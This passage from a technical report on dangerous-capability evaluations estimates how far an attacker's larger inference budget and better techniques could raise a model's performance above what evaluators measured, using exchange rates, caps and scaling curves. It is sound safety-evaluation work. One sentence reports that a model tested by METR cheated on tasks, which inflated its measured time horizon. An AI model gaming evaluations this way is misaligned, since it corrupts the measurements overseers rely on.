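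The effective-compute margin refers to the training compute of the whole baseline model, so the appropriate γ comes from models that differ mainly in overall scale, like Jones's players, and should not be averaged with Ord's RL figure.

### Estimates from recent language models

Ruiloba Portilla grouped published benchmark runs from many developers' models by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide, and averaged the ten best scores in each band at each level of token use. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

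Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives 14.4, a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude, so γ is 0.86. Ruiloba Portilla miscalculates the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would make γ 0.71.

The width of the bands matters more than this slip. Two models from those bands could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so γ could be between 0.43 and 1.3. The training compute of most closed models is also estimated, and the ten best runs mix older and newer training methods. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models with one order of magnitude more training compute, which puts γ near 1.

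A cleaner comparison uses one model at different stages of its training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) did this with OLMo-2-32B, an open model with publicly released intermediate checkpoints. It gave each checkpoint arithmetic problems with a mistake planted in the reasoning, and used the word "Wait," to prompt further thinking. Later checkpoints needed less test-time compute to solve the same number of problems. The paper reports trend lines rather than a single exchange rate, but the design is a good one for evaluators to copy because it keeps model size fixed.

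Two sets of scaling laws suggest that γ isn't constant. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a formula to 106 small models that each made k attempts at a question. Their measure of error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^g,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that remains however large the other quantities grow. (Here α and β are exponents, unrelated to Epoch AI's notation, and g replaces the authors' γ.) A, B and G are fitted constants. Each further tenfold increase in k removes less error than the one before. If g were 0.3, for instance, each would remove half as much as the previous one, so γ would halve with every order of magnitude of inference. Training more reduces the A and B terms, which makes further training less valuable and raises γ.

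Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested eight sizes of Pythia, an open model family, on school mathematics problems. Ten times more training compute cut the reducible part of the error by about 24% with one attempt per problem, and by about 58% with 10,000 attempts. The value of training thus depends on the inference budget, whereas Roberts and colleagues' fitted formula treats the two separately. Both results are a reason not to assume that a value of a measured at a small budget holds at a large one.

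An evaluator can't take γ directly from either set of laws. Roberts and colleagues fitted theirs to models with at most 901 million parameters, and both teams count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that checking answers takes no compute. At a talk Roberts gave on the work, reported in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), an audience member pointed out that post-training can make a model's answers more alike, so it does better on one attempt but gains less from thousands. Roberts agreed that the formula doesn't cover this trade-off.

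### Tokens or FLOP

The budget ratio is nearly the same in tokens as in FLOP because it concerns a single model, but γ compares models with different amounts of training, and those usually differ in size. For each token, a model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter (a parameter used to process that token). A larger model that needs fewer tokens may therefore save a much smaller share of computation than of tokens.

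The GPQA-Diamond figures show how much this can matter. If developers divide extra training compute evenly between model size and data, a model with ten times the training compute has about √10 ≈ 3.2 times the parameters. It needs 14.4 times fewer tokens, but each costs 3.2 times as much, so it saves only a factor of 4.6 in FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. The same data then give γ = 0.86 in tokens and γ = 1.5 in FLOP. In general, under this assumption about size,

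1/γ(FLOP) = 1/γ(tokens) − 0.5.

Jones reported 0.85 for compute, and Ruiloba Portilla's corrected figure is 0.86 for tokens. The two figures measure different things, so their closeness is partly a coincidence.

The estimate of γ also depends on whether inference is measured in tokens or dollars. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The token count fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. γ is therefore about twice as large in dollars as in tokens, whatever the difference in effective compute between the two models.

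Training compute alone doesn't determine performance at a given inference budget. Roberts and colleagues compared models with the same training compute and inference FLOP budget. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the budget allowed 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters, which solved 49.9%, and about two by a model with 455 million parameters, which solved 27.3%.

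Accounting for inference resources in more detail can favour larger models instead. *Kinetics* (2025) finds that using compute for longer reasoning is better than using it for a larger model only from about 14 billion parameters upwards. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five sizes of one family on more than 4,000 problems each. The larger models solved harder problems but showed little sign of using fewer tokens. If that holds elsewhere, small models can't always make up for their size by thinking longer, and γ will be close to zero on the problems they can't solve this way.

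The evaluator can make the correction in tokens or FLOP, as long as the budget ratio, γ and the capability curve all use the same unit. The capability curve in step three shows how performance rises with training at a fixed inference budget. If that budget is fixed in FLOP rather than tokens, a larger model gets fewer tokens, so the curve is flatter and a is smaller. Using the FLOP value of γ, 1.5, with a curve measured at a fixed token budget would overstate the gain by about 75%. Tokens are usually the easier choice because the budget ratio is normally in tokens already.

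### An estimate from two models of one family

An evaluator can estimate a rough γ on its own tests by running two models from one family, each at two or more inference budgets. gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are a convenient pair because OpenAI released them together and both have low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings. Ruiloba Portilla puts their training compute at 5.49 × 10²³ and 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ratio of 9, or 0.95 orders of magnitude.

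The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports these scores on GPQA-Diamond without tools, to which the table adds the log-odds.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.8% (0.27) | 71.5% (0.92) | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.1% (0.71) | 80.1% (1.39) | 0.68 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.47 | |

The larger model is ahead by 0.44 at low effort and 0.47 at high effort. Dividing the average by the 0.95 orders of magnitude between the models' training compute gives a = 0.48 per order of magnitude. Moving from low to high effort adds 0.66 on average, as much as 0.66/0.48 ≈ 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute would. Dividing this 1.4 by the increase in tokens between the two settings, also in orders of magnitude, gives γ. If high effort used 20 times as many tokens (an assumed figure), γ would be 1.4/1.3 ≈ 1.1 in tokens.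 Adjusting for the models' 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters would make it about 1.3 in FLOP.

The gains in the two rows are nearly equal, as they should be if the log-odds formula holds. On AIME 2025, however, the larger model leads by 0.54 at low effort but only 0.11 at high effort, where both models score above 90%. Repeating the calculation for the ten accuracy benchmarks in the model card, using scores without tools where the card reports both, gives very different values.

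| Benchmark | Orders of magnitude of training equivalent to moving from low to high effort |
|---|---|
| Tau-Bench Airline (customer service) | 0.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.8 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 1.2 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 1.4 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 2.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 2.9 |
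| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 7.9 |

Extra reasoning substitutes for the least training compute on tests of knowledge and customer service, and for the most on mathematics. Dividing by each benchmark's own token ratio would remove some of this spread, since models probably lengthen their reasoning more on mathematics than on recall. Some of the spread is also noise. GPQA-Diamond has only about 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three percentage points, while the gap between the models is nine or ten points. The very high value for AIME 2025 comes mostly from dividing by a tiny difference between two models that both score near the maximum.

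The training ratio of 9 may also be too large. The larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so most of the extra compute must have gone into training it longer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that training a model away from the best balance of size and data reduces its effective compute. If the two models differed only fourfold in effective compute, the GPQA-Diamond estimate would fall from 1.1 to 0.7.

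Ruiloba Portilla made a similar comparison using raw scores instead of log-odds. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, another customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. An evaluator should therefore estimate b separately for each model before averaging, and treat a large difference between the estimates as a sign that a single γ doesn't fit.

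An evaluator could improve on this example by logging the tokens used on every task, testing at four or five budgets instead of two, and fitting a and b to all the results together. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the tasks gives a range for γ. It helps to keep each resample's a and b as a pair, because a appears again in step three, where much of its error cancels.

### A distribution for γ

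The table collects the estimates. All but the last two rows describe methods that an attacker could use on a finished model, and compare them with training as a whole.

| Estimate | Rate as published or calculated | Inference unit | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 10× training replaces 15× search | Compute | 0.85 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, expensive verification | 1.45 orders of inference for 1 of training | Compute | 0.69 |
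| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap verification | 6 orders of inference for 3 of training | Compute | 0.5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tree search | 1.6 orders of inference for 1.6 of training | Compute | 1.0 |
| Forethought, summary of earlier work | 1 order of inference for 0.5 to 1 of training | Compute | 0.5 to 1 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA-Diamond | 14.4× tokens for 10× training | Tokens | 0.86 (0.71 as published) |
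| Ruiloba Portilla, long documents | About 10× tokens for 10× training | Tokens | About 1 |
| gpt-oss pair, GPQA-Diamond | 1.4 orders of training for an assumed 20× tokens | Tokens | 1.1 |
| Ord, RL compute only | 100× inference for 10,000× RL | Compute | 2 |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's token use | 36 units of inference for 30 of training | Compute | 1.2 |

To average the estimates, we first put them all in tokens. The conversion above gives 0.51 and 0.40 for the two repeated-sampling figures. The geometric mean of these and Ruiloba Portilla's 0.86 and 1 is 0.65. The gpt-oss results suggest a somewhat higher value, so a median of 0.7 is reasonable, and it happens to match Ord's rule of thumb. The equivalent in FLOP is about 1.1.

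For a domain like those in the table, a lognormal distribution for γ with a median of 0.7 and a 90% range of 0.35 to 1.4 covers all the token-based estimates. The standard deviation of log₁₀ γ is then 0.18. A lognormal keeps γ positive, and 1/γ is lognormal too, so the result doesn't depend on whether someone states the rate as γ or 1/γ.

No estimate in the table comes from hacking or biology. The gpt-oss benchmarks give some idea of how much γ can vary between domains. Their training equivalents have a standard deviation of 0.35 in log₁₀, although noise and unequal token ratios inflate it. Combining this spread with the 0.18 gives 0.40, which makes the 90% interval a factor of about 4.5 either way. Since the 0.35 is inflated, a factor of four seems fair, giving a range of 0.18 to 2.8 around the same median. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should start from this wider distribution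 and narrow it only after measuring a and b on at least two models with the relevant tests.

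## Turning the budget ratio into an effective-compute margin

Each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth γ orders of magnitude of training compute, so a budget ratio of r orders of magnitude is worth γ × r. Before any cap, the margin as a multiplier is

M = 10^(γ × r) = R^γ.

If the margin is M, a model with effective compute E should perform as well on the attacker's budget as a model with effective compute M × E would on the evaluator's. At γ = 0.7, budget shortfalls of 10, 100 and 1,000 times give margins of 5, 25 and 126, respectively.

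### Why the margin needs a cap

Training and inference can replace each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. The capped formula, m = γ × min(r, s), therefore excludes any budget beyond the usable span s.

The well-resourced team in the earlier table of attackers had a median r of 3.7. Without a cap, its margin at γ = 0.7 is 10^2.59, or about 390. If the model stops improving after 1.5 orders of magnitude of extra inference, the margin is 10^1.05, or about 11. Leaving out the cap would overstate the margin by a factor of about 35.

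The cap also limits the effect of a wrong guess about the attacker's wealth. A tenfold error changes the uncapped margin fivefold, but it doesn't change the capped margin once r is well above s.

### Finding where a model's curve flattens

Evaluators can seldom afford to run a whole test suite at a large budget, but they can run a sample of its tasks that way and plot the success rate against tokens. The usable span is then

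s = log₁₀(budget where the sample's curve flattens / budget used for the full suite),

or zero if the curve flattens before the suite's budget. Suppose the suite ran at 5 million tokens and the sample's curve flattens at 20 million. Then s = 0.6, and at γ = 0.7 the margin can't exceed 2.6, however rich the attacker. Tasks in the sample need no margin at all, because the evaluator has already seen how the model does on them with all the tokens it can use.

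McFadyen and colleagues test whether a curve has flattened by subtracting the score at half the largest budget from the score at the largest budget, then dividing by log₁₀ 2. This gives the growth rate in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, which they call weak if it is below 1. By this measure, all ten models they studied on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, at 10 million. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The two that had flattened were the oldest, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, which was already completing most of the attack.

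With typical sample sizes, this test is very sensitive to chance. The hacking results come from 71 tasks with five runs each, so one run that succeeds in the second half of its budget adds 0.28 points to the score, a growth rate of 0.94. Two such runs put the model over the threshold. On FrontierMath, with only 12 tasks, a single late success gives a rate of 5.5. Even if none of N independent runs succeeds late, the true share of late successes could be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence, so showing that growth is below 1 point takes about 1,000 runs.

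Percentage points are also a poor scale for dangerous-capability tests, where scores are often near zero. If the capability slope a is 1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to only 10% more training compute, but going from 2% to 3% corresponds to 2.6 times as much. It would be better to calculate the exchange rate in log-odds over the last stretch of the curve, and call the curve flat when that rate falls below, say, 0.1. Another tenfold increase in inference would then raise the margin by less than about 26%.

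Whatever the cutoff, γ has to be an average over the same span as s. Suppose γ starts at 0.7 and halves with each order of magnitude of inference budget, and the evaluator sets s = 4. Multiplying 4 by the initial 0.7 gives 2.8 orders of magnitude, or a margin of about 630×. Adding up the actual gains, 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.175 + 0.09, gives about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a margin of about 20×.

### Plateaus that an attacker could get past

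A curve can flatten because the test stopped the model. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the model got no feedback on correctness, that rule ended at least 92% of runs on four of their five main benchmarks, and fewer than 8% ran out of tokens. An attacker could start again with a different prompt. Turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long transcripts can also produce a false plateau. Before using a plateau to set s, the evaluator should check why runs ended and try fresh attempts as well as longer ones.

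A plateau can also be too short to rely on. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the model that kept running out of tokens gained almost nothing when its limit rose from 2.5 to 5 million. That doubling is only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker with 100 times the budget.

Evaluators also have to measure the usable span for each model. In *Beyond Success Rate*, most models stopped gaining on Cybench after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new challenges after 800. For an evaluator limited to 50 calls, s, measured in calls, would be near zero for most of those models and at least 1.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A value of s measured on older models is likely to be too low for a new one. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every release period, but the token count at which scores peaked generally grew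 over time.

When the plateau is known in dollars, s can be calculated from dollar amounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off in the low thousands of dollars per run. If the plateau were at $2,000, an evaluator with a $60 cap would have s = 1.5 on that task.

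### When the curve is still rising

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, that budget gives only a minimum for s. The best remedy is to continue the failed runs, since the successful ones don't need repeating. At $60 per 50 million tokens, the upper end of AISI's costs, extending 50 failed runs from 50 million to 500 million tokens each would cost about $27,000.

If that is too expensive, the evaluator can report a range. Suppose the suite ran at 5 million tokens, the sample was still improving at 50 million, and the attacker has r = 2.2. Then s is at least 1, which gives a margin of 5 at γ = 0.7. If the model can use the attacker's entire budget, s is 2.2 and the margin is 35.

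The shape of the curve can narrow this range. If the last tenfold increase in tokens raised the log-odds by half as much as the one before, and the halving continues, all further inference can add at most as much as that last increase did. In this example, the attacker's remaining 1.2 orders of magnitude would then give a margin of about 12. This is still an extrapolation, and it would fail if the model suddenly started solving harder tasks at a larger budget, so the report should keep the margin of 35 as the upper end.

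### How large a shortfall uses up a margin

A developer with a fixed safety margin can run the formula backwards. The budget ratio that uses up a margin M is

R = M^(1/γ).

| Margin in effective compute | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 27 | 15 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 720 | 225 |

The 4-fold row matches the increase in effective compute that used to trigger a full reassessment at Anthropic. At γ = 0.7, an attacker with about seven times the evaluator's inference budget gets the equivalent of a model that Anthropic would have considered different enough to test again. If the evaluator's cap is $60, the attacker needs about $430. For models just below a threshold, the 2025 policy let the company's Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than a 4-fold increase until stronger safeguards were in place, but it had no similar provision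 for inference.

These ratios are very sensitive to γ. As γ rises from 0.18 to 2.8, the range suggested earlier for untested domains, the shortfall that uses up a 4-fold margin falls from about 2,200-fold to 1.6-fold. Because of the cap, no budget is large enough to use up the margin if γ × s is less than log₁₀ M. At γ = 0.7, for example, no attacker's budget can use up a 4-fold margin if the model's curve flattens before seven times the evaluator's budget.

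### Measuring compute-equivalent gain

Attackers may also use better techniques than the evaluator did. Davidson and colleagues measure the value of a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach that higher performance without the technique.
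4. Divide C′ by C.

The models should all have the best balance of size and data for their training compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they looked for published cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a verifier, a model trained to recognise correct solutions, chose the best. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter version that answered once. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

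Where there were results for several model sizes, they could fit a curve and read C′ from it, but this sometimes gave estimates they considered implausibly high. For Minerva, which was fine-tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote among its answers, the fitted gain on one mathematics benchmark was 1.2 million.

Estimates can disagree even for a single technique. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of about 9 or more on some tasks with Google's PaLM models, but only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets with another model family. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless. Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the largest PaLM model, which was undertrained for its size and therefore too easy to match.

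A gain can also change with scale, so a figure from a small model may not apply to a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an example from that paper, in which switching from an older type of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to using 6.3 times as much compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

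### Counting the same spending twice

Several of the largest gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey came from techniques that use much more inference. The table compares these gains with the gain that the extra inference alone would bring at γ = 0.7.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference used, as a multiple | Gain expected from inference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 | 200 | 41 |
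| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 | About 80 | 21 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on some tasks | 10 | 5 |
| AlphaCode with 1,000 times more samples | Over 100 | 1,000 | 126 |
| Training the verifier on each step of a solution | About 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on some tasks | 1 | 1 |

For the verifier, the agent and AlphaCode, extra inference could account for the entire published lower bound. Suppose an attacker has 200 times the evaluator's budget, which is worth a margin of 41, and uses a verifier. Running the verifier takes the entire 200-fold budget, so multiplying 41 by a further 26 for the verifier would count the same inference twice and inflate the margin to nearly 1,100.

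To avoid this, the evaluator can compare the model with and without the technique at the same inference budget. Only the gain that remains is due to the technique. If t is its logarithm, the full margin is

m = γ × min(r, s) + t.

If the evaluator already used the technique in the original test, t is zero. Gains from fine-tuning belong in t because R excludes spending on fine-tuning. The evaluator should also measure s with the technique in use, since a good verifier can lengthen s.

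Without a test at equal budgets, the evaluator can estimate t from a published gain G and the multiple k of inference that it took:

t = log₁₀ G − γ × log₁₀ k, or zero if this is negative.

For chain-of-thought prompting, this leaves a factor of 1.8, and for step-by-step verifier training, the full factor of 8. For the ordinary verifier, it leaves nothing at γ = 0.7 but a factor of 1.8 at γ = 0.5, so the subtraction is only as accurate as the estimate of γ. Most of the published gains are also lower bounds, so t could be higher.

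Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* similarly separates the effect of training from the effect of extra thinking in newer models. It estimates that training models to reason brought a compute-equivalent gain of around 10, with a range of 1 to 100. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could compare the same trained model in both modes. The training and the extra thinking contributed about equally. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times more output tokens. If the total gain is 10, splitting it equally in orders of magnitude gives each a factor of about 3.2.

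Some of the gain attributed to training may still come from inference. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. At γ = 0.7, writing 2.5 times as many tokens accounts for a factor of 1.9, which would leave only about 1.7 for the training itself.

If the attacker has several new techniques, adding their values of t would probably overstate their combined gain. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is much lower than the product of the individual gains, although they had too little data to check. Testing the techniques together is safer.

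### A gain on only one kind of task

Suppose a technique improves a model on one kind of task as much as ten times more training would, but doesn't help on any other. Gains can be this uneven. Toolformer's gain was equivalent to over 20 times more training on some questions of fact and arithmetic, but it had no gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, improved at following instructions as much as it would have with more than 3,900 times more training, but didn't improve on many other benchmarks.

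Such a gain is hard to express as a single amount of effective compute. In 2025, Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets, such as coding and science. If that combination covered ten equally weighted kinds of task and averaged their gains in orders of magnitude, a tenfold gain on only one kind would raise effective compute by just 26%. The gain on that kind would have to be about a million-fold to reach the 4-fold trigger.

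How much the gain matters depends on which part of an attack it improves. Suppose an attack has two independent steps, and the model finds a way in 10% of the time and spreads through the network 90% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 9% of the time. With a = 1 for both steps, ten times as much training would raise this to 22%. A tenfold gain only in finding a way in would raise it to 21%, equivalent to about 8 times as much training for the whole attack. The same gain only in spreading would raise it to 9.6%, equivalent to about 1.2 times as much training.

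The budget margin has the same limitation, because extra inference also helps much more on some tasks than on others. A margin of 8 measured on hacking challenges can't be applied to biology, or even to every step of a network attack. For an attack with several steps, the evaluator should estimate m for each kind of step, project each success rate separately, and then combine the rates.

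## Reading projected capability off a scaling curve

The last step uses a capability curve, measured at a fixed inference budget, to estimate how well a model with 10^m times the effective compute would do on the evaluator's budget. The curve is roughly straight in log-odds, with slope a, and S-shaped in percentages, steepest at 50%.

### Placing the model by its score

The evaluator finds the point on the curve where the score equals the tested model's, moves right by m orders of magnitude, and reads off the score there.

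Starting from the model's training compute in FLOP is often impossible because that figure is missing. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 models and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model released in 2026. Raw FLOP also places a model too far left on the curve if its developer used better methods than those used for the curve's models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability about 6-fold a year, with a range from no reduction to 50-fold. At the central rate, a model trained a year later than those on the curve belongs about 0.8 orders of magnitude to the right of its raw FLOP.

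Here is an example with invented scores. Three earlier models from one developer, trained by the same method, solved 4%, 10% and 23% of a set of hacking tasks with a budget of 5 million tokens per task. A new model solves 30% with the same budget. The attacker has 20 times that budget, so at γ = 0.7 the margin is m = 0.91.

| Model | Effective compute (FLOP) | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
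| Earlier model 1 | 10^24 | 4% | −3.18 |
| Earlier model 2 | 10^25 | 10% | −2.20 |
| Earlier model 3 | 10^26 | 23% | −1.21 |
| New model | 10^26.4, from its score | 30% | −0.85 |
| New model on the attacker's budget | 10^27.3 | 51% | 0.05 |

A line through the three earlier models has a slope of a = 0.985, so the margin adds 0.985 × 0.91 ≈ 0.90 to the new model's log-odds and raises its score from 30% to 51%. If the developer's threshold is half the tasks, the model stays under it on the evaluator's budget and crosses it on the attacker's. Suppose the new model also took 10^26 FLOP to train. Placing it on the line by its training compute would ignore whatever improvement raised the score from 23% to 30%, and the projection would be only 42%.

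On a straight line, the gain in log-odds is a × m wherever the model starts. The starting position still matters because it shows how far the projected point lies from the data. Here, that point is 1.3 orders of magnitude beyond the largest model used to fit the line.

### Curves for a single test

The best curve is for the dangerous-capability test itself, with several models from one family, because the slope then belongs to the tasks that matter. How well such a curve extrapolates depends on the scores behind it. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

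−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the success rate, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

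A standard S-shaped curve did much worse in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to Delphi, a set of open models trained at 12 levels of compute. The largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP underestimated that score by 12 points, although it only had to extrapolate tenfold. Most of the smaller models had scored close to zero.

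The projection also depends on the choice of formula. In the invented example, fitting Krajewski and colleagues' formula to the same three models gives a projection of 43% instead of 51%, which is on the other side of the threshold. A good fit to existing data doesn't show which formula is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve that kept rising and one that levelled off both fit the measured scores well, but the better predictor of later scores varied between training runs and benchmarks. An evaluator should fit at least two formulas and report each projection.

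In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to very small models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, extrapolated successfully across one order of magnitude, but further out small sampling differences grew into large disagreements. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that scores on some tasks don't rise consistently with scale. A margin of 0.91 is about as much as a fitted curve can support, and only if the tested model is within the range of the data. The well-resourced team's uncapped margin of 390 is far too large.

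### Composite indices and public models

Few evaluators have a whole family of models that have taken the same dangerous-capability test. A composite index lets them draw on models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and assumes that

log-odds of success = v × (θ − d),

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and v is the benchmark's slope. In the 2025 version, Ho and colleagues found that ten times more training compute raised θ by 0.39 on average across three families of Meta's Llama models, with a range of 0.28 to 0.46. A margin of 0.91 is then worth about 0.35, or a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

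How much this raises a test score depends on the test. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 0.35 on the old scale is roughly 9 points on the new one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Nine points would raise a score of 20% to 62% on ARC-AGI but only to 34% on WeirdML. To use the index, an evaluator therefore needs to estimate the slope, v, for the dangerous-capability test from several indexed models' scores on it.

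A single index also doesn't show where a model is specialised. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and the software engineering index would probably suit a hacking test better than the general one. Extrapolating the index's trend from September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived.

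A closely related method is the observational scaling law. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted one to about 100 public models by reducing their benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities and predicting harder tasks from those. In this approach, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability, and effective compute is meant to remove that difference. Such laws predict better than those based on compute or parameter counts, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Ruan could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests, which is encouraging for evaluators whose agent tests are expensive. Evaluators still need a compute slope from at least one family to turn m into a gain in capability.

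With thousands of public models, researchers can check whether a curve stays valid as methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of training compute, then compared it with models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more than the intended 2% of newer models beat the curve. The comparison covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation to larger models.

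Zhang and colleagues' curve also gives a rough estimate of what better fine-tuning could add to a model whose training compute is known. The estimate is the gap between the model's score and the curve at that compute. This gain belongs in t, the term for better techniques.

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for each model as

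log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t),

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls with length. (This t has nothing to do with the term for techniques.) Hours of human work are easier to picture than index points, but the published trend plots h against release date, not compute. Costa found only seven models with both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute.

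An evaluator can avoid this problem by converting the margin into time. At the growth rate Anthropic estimated, 0.91 orders of magnitude corresponds to about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 197 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023, so the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.1 or 3.1, respectively, over those seven months. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from capability scores to time horizons, under which the gain of 0.35 calculated above would multiply the horizon by 3.7.

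A threefold gain in time horizon can represent different gains in capability, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A projected rise from 5 to 15 minutes may represent almost no gain in capability.

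Time-horizon measurements become unreliable for strong models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, METR found that reasonable choices of curve changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. A threefold gain would take that model to about 36 hours, longer than any task in the suite. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Horizons also depend on the token budget, so all the models on the curve need the same budget.

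The trend over time is uncertain too. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that METR's original study didn't rule out other kinds of growth. Forecasts can also be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the best model at the end of 2026, which its author soon considered too low.

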